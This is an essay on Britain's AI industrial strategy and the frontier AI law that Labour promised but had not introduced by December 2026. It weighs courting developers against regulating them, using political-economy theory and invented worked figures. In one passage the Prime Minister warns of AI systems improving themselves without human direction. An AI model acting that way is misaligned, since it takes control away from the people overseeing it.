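# Britain's ambition to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker" and its missing frontier AI law

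## What Britain set out to build and what it promised to regulate

The British government says it wants Britain to have more companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), some of them British, and it has committed billions of pounds to this aim. Before it won power in July 2024, the Labour Party also promised to pass a law binding the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by December 2026 the government had introduced no such bill. Critics believe that the effort to build up the industry has got in the way of regulating it. Ministers reply that testing models by agreement with their developers works better than a statute would.

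"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the best known of these frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Britain is a middle power, with economic and diplomatic weight but without the market size or leading AI companies of the United States or China. Ministers describe it as the world's third-largest AI market, but the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company, is a partial exception.

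### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

In July 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, commissioned a national AI plan from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research. Kyle announced the plan to Parliament on 13 January 2025 in the statement *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains 50 recommendations. The government responded to each the same day in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) and marked 47 of them "agree".

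The phrase "AI maker, not an AI taker" comes from the third and last part of Clifford's plan. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, explained in his foreword to the response that some countries will make breakthroughs and export them, others will have to import them, and Britain should be in the first group. Clifford meant two things by the phrase. Britain should be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI", including foreign companies as well as British ones. It should also have "national champions", home-grown companies that the state helps to become world leaders, at the important layers of the industry, from computing hardware to finished products.

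These are different goals, and the plan blurs them. Clifford counted DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", though Google has owned it since 2014. On that reading, a large American-owned laboratory in London partly fulfils the ambition to be an AI maker, but a stricter reading would exclude it because its parent company in California makes the final decisions about its models.

Clifford argued that Britain should make AI to gain influence as well as money. He said that if progress continued at the rate of the previous five years, AI would be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029. The people and countries making decisions about how AI systems operate, what values they reflect and how to keep them safe would then hold great power over everyone else. Without a stake in advanced AI, Britain could find such decisions "made entirely outside our borders".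 He called the investment an asymmetric bet because Britain would gain better infrastructure and skills even if progress stalled, and would have a say in AI's development if it continued.

The argument is weakest where it moves from hosting or part-owning a company to influencing what it does. Clifford wanted the state to offer frontier companies investment, sites for data centres, valuable public data, help with recruiting from abroad and close work with the security services. "In exchange", the state would get a share of the profits and influence over governance. He did not set out what a company would have to concede. The plan's best example of British influence is a public testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, which earned its standing by examining models and owned no part of the companies that made them.

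Clifford argued for far-reaching state intervention because he did not expect the market alone to fund a new challenger to the leading companies, especially in the following two or three years. His models were Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, both of which steered private industry towards sectors that officials had picked.

He treated regulation as compatible with all of this. He called Britain's "pro-innovation" approach a strength compared with more regulated jurisdictions and wanted to keep it, but in recommendation 23 he also wrote that it was "essential to act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated". His one condition was that any regulation should, as a top priority, preserve the trust and collaboration that the testing institute had built up. Ministers now use a similar argument against making tests compulsory.

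### What the government put on offer

The UK government said in its press release for the plan that the 50 measures would make the country "irresistible to AI firms". A year later it listed its progress in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), the source of most of the sums below.

The Sovereign AI Unit is the instrument closest to Clifford's idea of national champions. It can spend up to £500 million investing in and supporting British AI companies, and it also gives them computing power. Its early work was modest. It provided £8 million for a consortium building a drug discovery dataset and computing time for a Cambridge model of materials, and it expanded a fellowship for AI talent. The government scheduled a larger second phase for April 2026 under James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton. The state has since become a shareholder in Ineffable Intelligence,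 a London AI company.

In AI Growth Zones, the government speeds up planning approval and access to electricity so that foreign and domestic companies can build data centres. It chose Culham in Oxfordshire as the first, with a planned capacity of 100 megawatts that could rise to 500. By January 2026 it had designated five zones, including two in Wales and one in Scotland, and set aside £5 million for each to encourage local use of AI. It credited the five with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Those totals mostly reflect plans, since the government still listed taking the zones "from designation to delivery" as work to be done.

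The third instrument is public computing power, or "compute". The government committed £2 billion to expand it twentyfold by 2030. It switched on a supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, in July 2025. It also set aside up to £250 million for cloud capacity and planned to increase capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026. Researchers, businesses and start-ups can use these machines free of charge.

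In his footnotes, Clifford assumed that AI's need for computing power would keep growing fourfold each year, or about 1,000-fold over five years (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024). The target of a twentyfold rise in public capacity falls far behind that. He also expected a pound to buy eight times as much computing by 2030, so the expansion would cost roughly two and a half times the earlier level of spending. Public machines on this scale can support university research and young companies, but they cannot supply a company competing at the frontier for long. Clifford expected the public share to be the smallest part of the country's computing power. The rest has to come from private investors, many of them foreign. Companies had announced more than £25 billion of spending on British data centres between July 2024 and the plan's publication.

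The government also signed a memorandum of understanding with each of three frontier developers. These memoranda record what both sides intend, but neither side can enforce them in court.

- **Anthropic, February 2025.** The company and the government agreed to explore uses of its model Claude in public services and to share what they learned about AI's effects on the economy.
- **OpenAI, July 2025.** The company agreed to explore investing in British data centres and to share more technical information with the government's testers. The government would look for places to use its models in areas such as justice and education.
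- **Google DeepMind, December 2025.** The company promised British scientists priority access to some of its scientific models, planned an automated materials laboratory in Britain, and widened its joint safety research with the government.

The same documents thus cover safety cooperation, investment and sales to the public sector. Supporters can see this as the bargain Clifford proposed, influence in return for help, while critics can see a government asking for safety information as a favour from companies whose money it also wants.

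### The promise to regulate

In the growth chapter of its 2024 election manifesto, *Kickstart economic growth*, Labour promised to ensure that AI was safe by introducing "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI ...", and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Two paragraphs earlier it had promised an industrial strategy that would support the AI sector and remove planning barriers to data centres, so the party evidently saw no conflict between regulating AI companies and supporting the industry.

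The pledge broke with the approach of the outgoing Conservative government, which had asked existing regulators to use the powers they already had. For frontier models, the Conservatives relied on voluntary commitments from developers, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained before the election. Labour's plan was also much narrower than the European Union's AI Act, which covers many uses of AI across the economy, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

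Labour never published a draft of this frontier bill, so its expected content can only be inferred from what politicians said. In opposition, Kyle said frontier developers would have to report plans to train models beyond certain capabilities, carry out safety tests under independent oversight, and protect their information securely. Bird & Bird recorded that in February 2024 he promised a statutory code requiring companies to share test results. In *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, the law firm Osborne Clarke understood the plan as turning companies' voluntary promises into law and requiring them to release safety data.

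The first official text was weaker than the manifesto. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), delivered on 17 July, the new government set out its programme for the parliamentary session and said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The published version names a planned bill in brackets after most measures, but not after this one. Reuters, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), reported that the speech contained more than 35 bills but did not propose a specific law on AI.

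The commitment became firmer in January 2025, in the same week as the Action Plan. In its reply to recommendation 23, the government said it would consult on legislation to protect the country from "critical risks" in the next generation of the most powerful models. It argued that the law would also help growth by giving companies certainty about the rules. In a written answer on 15 January, titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, confirmed that new binding requirements would build on promises companies had made at summits in Bletchley and Seoul. The government had also told a Commons committee that it agreed an AI-specific law was needed and would consult shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The law firm A&O Shearman noted in *UK Government response to report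 on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that one question for the consultation was which models the law should cover.

Ministers then repeatedly postponed the bill. It does not appear in the January 2026 progress report, in which the government said it had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions.

### The AI Security Institute

In place of a law, Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with the companies that make them. The previous government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. Much of its importance comes from pre-deployment testing, in which it checks models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking into computer systems, while developers still have time to add safeguards before release.

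AISI is large for a body of its kind. The government gave it £240 million in the 2025 spending review. By January 2026 it employed more than 100 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and had tested 30 frontier models.

AISI has no power to compel anyone. It "is not a regulator", the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote, and it depends on cooperation that a company can withdraw. According to the committee, this means that AISI has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or hearing about an incident, and that a company has no obligation to act if AISI's experts judge its model dangerous and the company disagrees.

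In January 2025 the government said it intended to make AISI a statutory body, meaning one established by an Act of Parliament. That alone would have changed little for developers. A statutory institute is harder for a later minister to abolish, but it can demand access to a model only if Parliament also grants it that power. SCL's summary of the government's reply describes the aim as strengthening AISI's *voluntary* work with developers, and the binding requirements were a separate promise.

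### What a frontier law could contain

The committee published its report on 18 November 2026 and identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. These gaps are a fair list of what a frontier AI law might address.

| Gap | What a law could add |
|---|---|
| Acceptable harm | A definition of which risks are too great to allow |
| Access to models | A public body's right to examine a model without the developer's consent |
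| Safety claims | Independent checks on what developers report about their own models |
| Use inside the company | Rules for training, for keeping models contained and for using them before release |
| Evidence before release | A duty to show that a model is safe enough to release |
| Incidents | A duty to report serious failures to the authorities |
| Power to stop | Orders to restrict or halt a model's use |
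| Irreversible release | Extra safeguards for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and no one can recall |
| Liability | Clear routes to compensation for people whom a model harms |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report dangers |

These measures would burden a company to very different degrees. A duty to report incidents takes some staff time but leaves the company free to release what it likes, while an order to halt can keep a product off the market. Evidence that one measure deters investment is therefore little evidence that the others do, and anyone who claims that "regulation" drives companies away needs to specify which duty they mean.

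A law must also specify which companies it covers. A location rule applies to companies that develop AI inside a country, so in Britain it would cover work at Google DeepMind's London headquarters but not a model trained wholly in California. A market rule applies to any company whose models people use in the country, wherever it trains them. A company could escape a location rule by moving its researchers, but it would have to give up its British customers to escape a market rule.

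British law already applies to AI in many ways. Carl Heaton, a technology consultant, lists data protection, equality and consumer protection law in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (2026). An employer whose recruitment software unfairly rejects women can face a discrimination claim whether or not the software uses AI. These laws mostly cover how organisations use AI and the people it affects. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the overall picture "patchy and confused" and found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. The bill it wants is broader than the one Labour promised, because its concerns extend well beyond frontier models to issues such as biased profiling of prisoners and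 facial recognition in public places.

One measure before Parliament could apply to AI developers themselves. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 the government proposed amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to add powers over AI companies anywhere in the world.

### The position in December 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026 and raised AI's standing in government. He gave the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, a place at Cabinet meetings, and in November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

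On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI systems could improve themselves without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails for it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The second and third guardrails match incident reporting and independent verification in the committee's catalogue. So far, Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent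 and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models.

A dedicated British law would come after international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that a country which imposed one might lose access to the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). In the same interview, he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). When Labour was in opposition, Kyle had listed safety testing under independent oversight among the requirements for frontier developers. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business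 committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

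## The view that courting developers keeps Britain from regulating them

The government's critics think ministers hold back from regulating frontier developers because they want those companies' investment, products and goodwill. They had suspected this for nearly two years when Jonathan Reynolds came close to confirming it, warning that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it made testing compulsory. But the critics disagree about how this happens, and some of the best-known complaints about the missing bill do not mention investment.

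### Who has made the charge

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised the suspicion in March 2025 that deference to Washington was holding up Britain's AI bill. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, reported that the committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, why there was no bill and whether this was a response to "the significant criticism of Europe's approach to AI" by JD Vance, the American vice-president, and the businessman Elon Musk. The government, not Onwurah, brought up investment. A spokesperson said ministers were refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment", even though the law was meant to restrain companies.

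Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has long campaigned for an AI law. He introduced his own bill in 2023 and again in March 2025, when he said that the government "seems to have changed tack" (Lewis Silkin, *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US*, 2025). Two months later he told a business conference that having to choose between innovation and regulation was "complete nonsense" (Hogg, *'Complete nonsense' to choose between AI innovation and regulation*, 2025). In a Lords debate he opened on 4 June 2026, he called the supposed choice "a falsehood that recurs with tedious inevitability" and said that telecoms regulation had helped that industry grow (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

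Holmes therefore accuses ministers of wrongly believing that they must choose between regulation and investment. His argument is hard to reconcile with the view that competition for investment makes regulation impossible. If good rules attract investors, as he thinks, ministers are making a mistake they could correct.

In the same debate, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander of Cleveden gave a more structural explanation. She said the fact that companies, not government laboratories, are developing AI "partly explains the regulatory squeamishness". America fears falling behind China, she said, while "the UK fears impeding growth" and points to Europe as a warning. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, then said heavy-handed rules would put Britain at a competitive disadvantage, and his fellow Conservative Lord Markham warned against "tying our hands" in a winner-takes-all contest.

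The minister who replied, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, agreed with Holmes that regulation and growth "are not a trade-off". Lord Harper, another Conservative, asked why the government had dropped its original commitment. She answered that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors. She did not mention investment. Her answer also did not address the training of general-purpose models, which regulators that oversee uses of AI in medicine or finance do not cover.

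Two articles from September 2025 describe the same delay differently. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high*, the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney demanded the promised bill and said the technology department had produced neither a bill nor a consultation, nor set a date for either. She accused the department of breaking promises but made no argument about investment. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* did make that argument, contrasting ministers' eagerness to brand Britain as a hub for innovation with their reluctance to legislate. Peter Kyle had just told an audience in the City of London that Britain could become the most attractive home for fast-growing technology companies.

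City AM also cited YouGov polling in which 90% of the public supported approval before companies train frontier models. If voters want rules, fear of voters cannot explain why there are none, which lends some support to the critics' suspicion. But support in a poll is little evidence that the issue would change how people vote. Support may also be weaker when a question mentions foreign competition. In the June debate, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones cited findings by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that 89% of the public wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, while 48% rejected lighter rules to keep pace with other countries.

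In September 2026 the press reported that "Lords" had called for a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. The call came from individual peers, including Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, and not from a select committee report. They had proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for its Grand Committee stage, where any member of the Lords can help examine a bill line by line. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes the text, which would let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise important computer networks and that this had created a catastrophic risk. The minister would then have to report to Parliament within seven days.

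Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (2026). His argument was about national security, and he did not accuse ministers of putting investors first. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available elsewhere. The government did not cite investment as a reason.

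### Three claims that critics run together

A government can court AI developers and regulate them at the same time, so the boldest claim, that the two policies are logically inconsistent, is false. Britain has a large pharmaceutical industry and forbids the sale of medicines that its regulator has not approved. It also has a large banking industry and tells banks how much capital to hold. Labour promised both AI policies in one chapter of its manifesto. They would contradict each other only if "irresistible to AI firms" meant free of every burden, which ministers have never said.

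A more modest claim is that courting developers and regulating them conflict in practice. When Britain and the United States announced a technology agreement, Sarah Cameron, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said the challenge for Britain was to encourage investment and partnerships without compromising the approach to regulation "it has committed to". The OpenAI memorandum illustrates the conflict, since it covers both data centres and technical information for testers. The same minister opens a company's new office and decides how heavily to regulate it, and every proposed duty gives the company something to bargain over. This would probably lead to delays, consultations and narrower laws, but governments tolerate such conflicts in most industries.

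The most important claim is that competition for investment prevents a middle power from regulating frontier developers, whoever its ministers are and whatever they believe about safety. If so, a new prime minister or a better-drafted bill would make little difference. Other middle powers should also be unable to regulate these developers, unless they have no investment to lose or have found rules that investors cannot avoid. Political economists have studied claims like this since the 1970s, in industries from copper to cars, and have developed theories about what must be true for the argument to hold.

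### How companies can have power without asking for anything

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, gave the classic account in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He observed that in a market economy private companies decide what to build, whom to hire and where to invest. Those decisions largely determine employment and growth, and voters tend to remove governments that preside over a slump. A government can forbid a company to do something but cannot order it to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials therefore learn to consider what companies need before any company asks, and they come to see business leaders as performing a public function, with a better claim to be heard than an ordinary interest group.

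In "The Market as Prison" (1982), Lindblom added that the penalty for displeasing business is automatic. A company that cancels a factory after a new tax may be doing so only because the factory has become less profitable, not to punish anyone. When enough companies make the same calculation, unemployment rises and the government suffers, even though nobody has lobbied, threatened or conspired. A search of ministers' diaries for meetings with frontier developers could therefore find nothing improper without disproving Lindblom's theory.

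This is also the theory's weakness, because if ministers can defer to business without leaving evidence, deference looks the same as indifference or an honest belief that a law is premature. The historical record is mixed too. David Vogel, another American political scientist, argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that business power rises and falls. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American companies repeatedly lost fights over clean air, workplace safety and consumer protection, although they controlled investment then as they do now.

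Lindblom thought that business also depends on government. The New York Review of Books, in its review of *Politics and Markets*, drew from the book the rule that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. A frontier developer that wants to expand in Britain needs planning permission, a grid connection and visas for its researchers. Lindblom also thought governments could use financial favours to offset severe regulation. On this view, subsidies and rules are part of the same bargain, and Britain's mistake would be that it offered the favours without asking for anything binding in return.

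The economist Albert Hirschman explained where a company's bargaining strength comes from. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that people can respond to decline in a firm, an organisation or a state by leaving (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave. In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), Hirschman applied the idea to wealth. Montesquieu and Adam Smith had welcomed the growth of movable property in the 18th century because a ruler who taxed merchants arbitrarily would see their money go abroad. Hirschman pointed out that such capital flight could also obstruct a modern government.

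A frontier developer can lobby ministers directly and can also threaten to build its next laboratory in Paris. Landowners can only lobby, because they cannot move their land. A small company can move abroad, but a minister may not notice, and a threat to leave is powerful only when the government would badly miss what leaves. In short, critics argue that Britain's ambition to be an AI maker leads it to place more value on having frontier developers in the country, which makes their threats to leave more effective.

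Research on regulatory chill applies these ideas to laws that governments never pass. In the 1990s many environmentalists predicted a "race to the bottom" in which countries would repeal their pollution rules to attract factories. Gareth Porter argued in a 1999 article that the more likely danger was getting "stuck at the bottom", where countries kept their existing rules but hesitated to tighten them. The damage from failing to pass a law is harder to see than the damage from repealing one.

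Later work on chill concentrated on investment treaties, which let foreign companies claim compensation from a state before an arbitration panel. Kyla Tienhaara's *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World* (2018) distinguishes several ways a possible claim can stop a rule: officials may avoid drafting it, shelve a particular proposal after a company threatens to sue, or wait to see how a dispute ends in another country. In 2013, for example, New Zealand's government announced that it would hold back plain packaging for cigarettes until legal challenges to Australia's law had been settled. A developer that threatens to cancel an investment is not bringing an arbitration claim, but the effect on officials drafting a rule could be similar.

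Regulatory chill is hard to prove because a researcher has to show that a government would have acted if it had not been afraid. Britain is an unusually good case in one respect, because Labour's manifesto records the rule the party wanted before it took office. But the manifesto cannot show why the bill did not follow. A change of mind, a crowded parliamentary timetable or pressure from Washington could explain that instead.

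In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how the balance of power can shift from a company towards the state, a pattern he called the "obsolescing bargain". Before a mining company digs, it can go elsewhere, so a government that wants the mine has to offer low taxes and few conditions. Once the company has built shafts, railways and smelters, it cannot take them away. The risk that the mine would fail has also passed, so the original terms begin to look generous. The government then raises taxes or adds conditions, and the company accepts them as long as staying is better than abandoning what it has built. The standard example is Chile, which raised taxes on its American-owned copper mines and nationalised them in 1971.

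Vernon's pattern may not hold for frontier AI, which differs from a copper mine in several ways. If it does hold, Britain's leverage is at its lowest now, while many of the promised data centres exist only as announcements, and will grow as companies build them. A minister who wants both investment and regulation might do well to wait. But the most valuable ingredients of frontier AI are researchers and trained models, and both can move. Chips lose their value within a few years, so a data centre needs continual new investment, which its owner can withhold. Many data centres don't belong to the AI developer, and a government gains little hold over OpenAI from a building that somebody else owns. Investors also know that their bargaining position weakens once they have built, and can ask for assurances before they commit their money.

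### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how much the structural claim depends on its assumptions. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a government values a new rule at B and a planned investment at V. If it passes the rule, the company will invest elsewhere with probability p. The government gains B for certain and loses p × V on average, so it regulates only if B is greater than p × V.

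Suppose the rule is worth £300 million to the country and the investment £1 billion. If ministers put the chance of losing the investment at 20%, the expected loss is £200 million and they should pass the rule. If they put it at 50%, the expected loss is £500 million and they should not. They are indifferent when the chance of losing the investment (p) equals the value of the rule (B) divided by the value of the investment (V), which here is 30%.

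Ministers act on their own estimate of the chance that a rule will drive an investment away, and the company has every reason to exaggerate that chance. They may also misjudge V, the investment's value to the country. A company that announces £1,000 million of spending on a data centre may use most of it to buy imported chips. If the country's real gain is £400 million, a rule worth £300 million should pass unless the chance of losing the investment exceeds 75%. But ministers get little credit for preventing a disaster, and so may undervalue the rule. A minister who counts its benefit as only £100 million, and values the investment at the full £1,000 million, will abandon the rule once the chance of losing the investment passes 10%.

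The probability also depends on the duty, and should be much lower for incident reporting than for a power to halt research.

Competition between countries makes the problem worse. Suppose two similar countries both want an investment worth £1,000 million, and each would gain £300 million from having the rule. If their policies match, the developer is equally likely to choose either country. If only one has the rule, the developer goes to the other. The table gives the average result for one country, in millions of pounds.

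| | The other country has the rule | The other country has no rule |
|---|---|---|
| **This country has the rule** | 300 + 500 = 800 | 300 + 0 = 300 |
| **This country has no rule** | 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 | 0 + 500 = 500 |

If the other country regulates, this one gets £1,000 million without the rule and £800 million with it. If the other country doesn't, this one gets £500 million without the rule and £300 million with it. Either way, it is £200 million better off without the rule, and the same is true of the other country. Both therefore go without and get £500 million each, although they would have had £800 million each if both had regulated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here even though neither government is corrupt or misinformed and no company has threatened anyone. This is the critics' most rigorous argument, and it also gives ministers a respectable reason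 to want an international agreement before they regulate.

In the example, neither country regulates only because the developer cares so much about the rule. If the developer instead mainly wanted good researchers and cheap electricity, being the only country with the rule might cut a country's chance of winning the investment from 50% to 30%. Regulating would then cost £200 million in expected investment and bring a benefit of £300 million. Each country would do better with the rule whatever the other did, so both would adopt it. The countries compete for the investment in both cases, so competition alone does not prevent regulation; the outcome depends on how strongly a rule affects the developer's choice of location.

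### Why the kind of rule matters

The example so far has assumed a location rule. Much of the structural argument fails under a market rule, which applies based on where a model's users are rather than where its developer has offices.

Suppose a developer earns £200 million a year in profit from British customers, and complying with a British rule would cost it £20 million a year. Moving its London office abroad would cost the equivalent of £5 million a year. Under a location rule, which applies to developers based in Britain, the company would save £15 million a year by moving. Under a market rule, which applies to developers with British customers, it would pay £5 million to move and still have to pay the £20 million. It could avoid that only by giving up its British customers, which would save £20 million but cost £200 million, so it would stay and comply.

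The contest between the two countries also changes if each country's rule applies to everyone who sells there. The rule then has no effect on where the developer builds, so each country keeps an even chance of the £1,000 million investment. A country gets £800 million with the rule and £500 million without it, whatever its rival decides, so both regulate without needing a treaty.

The peers' "kill switch" amendment matters here because its reach doesn't depend only on where a company builds. An earlier version, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed in the Commons with the campaign group ControlAI, concerned the shutdown of data centres in Britain, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. A company could avoid that rule by building in Norway. Clement-Jones and Kidron kept the data centres but added AI systems that a substantial number of people in Britain can use, wherever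 the computers are. In a separate amendment, Kidron proposed that AISI approve certain AI products before companies could make them available in Britain, a rule based purely on access to the market. The clause the government put forward in October would also reach companies anywhere in the world, as Smith reported.

A market rule does expose a country to a different threat. A developer that will not move its office may still delay a model's release in Britain or withhold it, which is what worried Reynolds. The same calculation applies. If access to the newest models is worth £2,000 million to the country and the rule is worth £300 million, the rule is worth having only if the chance of losing access is below 15%. Access could be worth far more than any data centre because so much of the economy may come to rely on these models, so even a small risk of losing it would matter. But a company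 that carries out the threat also loses paying customers, possibly to its rivals. Evidence is needed on how often developers have carried out such threats.

A developer's location still affects how easily it can be regulated. A regulator can inspect an office in London, question its managers and collect a fine from its bank account, but a company with no staff or property in the country can be slow to answer letters. That gives developers some reason to keep their British presence small. It also means that attracting frontier developers makes regulation easier, because it brings people and assets within the regulator's reach.

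### When strict rules spread instead

Strict rules sometimes spread from one government to others. Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) contrasts two American examples. Delaware attracted company registrations with laws that managers liked, so a race to the bottom in any field is sometimes called a "Delaware effect". California set tougher limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers needed Californian buyers, so they built cleaner cars, and other states then adopted California's standards. Vogel called this the "California effect".

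He found that it was most likely when a large, rich market set the stricter rule and when companies already meeting the standard stood to gain from its spread. A manufacturer that has paid for cleaner engines would like its competitors to pay for them too. Trade agreements could help by giving powerful countries a way to press their standards on others. The difference between Delaware and California is much the same as that between rules that depend on where a company is located and rules that depend on where it sells. A company can register in Delaware without moving anything else, but it cannot sell a car in Los Angeles without being subject to the Californian market's rules.

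Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, specified the conditions more exactly in her 2012 article "The Brussels Effect" and a 2020 book of the same name. She asked why companies around the world often follow European Union rules even where no law requires it, and she identified five conditions. Britain meets some of them more fully than others.

| Bradford's condition | Britain and frontier AI |
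|---|---|
| A market too large to abandon | Doubtful. Britain is a substantial AI market, but it has about 70 million people against the EU's 450 million. |
| The capacity to make and enforce rules | Half met. AISI has the technical skill but no power to demand access or impose a penalty. |
| The political will to set strict rules | Not met so far. Polls show public support, but the government has introduced no bill. |
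| Targets that cannot move away | Met by a market rule, because British users stay where they are. Not met by a location rule. |
| Companies find it impractical to keep separate standards for separate countries | Depends on the duty. A safety flaw fixed before release is usually fixed for everyone, but a company can report incidents in one country only. |

The first and last conditions limit British influence. A developer can block users in one country fairly easily, and Britain's share of its sales is modest. If a British rule were much stricter than those in larger markets, a company might release its model later in Britain. Britain is unlikely to set global standards on its own, as the EU sometimes has.

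This does not mean that Britain cannot regulate at home, because Bradford was explaining how one jurisdiction's rules come to shape conduct elsewhere. A British duty to report incidents would be useful to the British authorities even if no other country copied it, as long as developers preferred complying to leaving. A smaller country can also take advantage of rules that a larger one has already made. If a developer must write a safety report for Brussels, sending a copy to London takes almost no extra work and gives it little reason to leave the British market. The case against British regulation is therefore stronger for duties that only Britain would impose than for duties that developers already perform elsewhere.

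### Retaliation, signals and fear

Under a market rule, a developer cannot avoid the requirements by moving its laboratory. The argument that competition for investment prevents regulation therefore needs some other reason why a company would withdraw investment, or why ministers would expect it to.

A developer might cancel a British project in retaliation, accepting a loss to warn other governments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a British rule costs the company £20 million a year and that cancelling the project would cost it £50 million. If the rule would stay in force regardless, cancelling makes no sense as a response to Britain alone. But if ten other countries were preparing to copy the rule, at £20 million a year each, deterring half of them would save the company £100 million a year. Retaliation is therefore most plausible when a law is new and other governments are watching.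 It is less plausible when several developers compete, because the one that cancels bears the loss while all of them benefit.

A foreign government can also retaliate on its companies' behalf, which was Onwurah's concern. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* similarly links the bill's delay to efforts to align Britain with the new American administration and avoid tariffs. This threat has little to do with where a developer puts its offices, because the pressure falls on steel or cars. A market rule offers no protection from that pressure and may even provoke more of it, since the rule applies directly to American companies operating from America. If the threat of retaliation is what has held Britain back, courting investors is not the main cause, and refusing every data centre would not free ministers to regulate. Establishing what delayed the bill in practice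 requires evidence from the record of the period.

Investors may also treat a law as a signal. A company choosing a site for a data centre cares about taxes, planning decisions and electricity prices over many years. It might take a frontier AI law as a sign that Britain is becoming a difficult place to do business, and expect further rules that raise the cost of operating there. Building elsewhere would then make sense, even though the law itself costs the company the same wherever it is located. But a narrow law with a clear threshold might instead reassure investors who have heard ministers promise an undefined bill since 2024. The theory does not predict which reaction investors will have.

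That leaves ministers' fear, which can deter regulation without any retaliation or signal. If ministers believe a rule will drive investment away, they will hold back even when the risk is close to zero. The officials Lindblom describes, who anticipate what business wants before it asks, are especially prone to this, as are governments that measure success by announced investment. A company can encourage the fear with little risk, because a government that gives in never finds out whether the company was bluffing.

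Fear probably explains more about British politics than any of the equations, given how openly peers described it in June. But it supports the structural claim much less strongly, because a mistaken belief can give way to evidence, a bolder minister or the experience of a neighbouring country that regulates and loses nothing, while a prisoner's dilemma persists even when everyone in it understands it.

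### When the state owns shares in a developer

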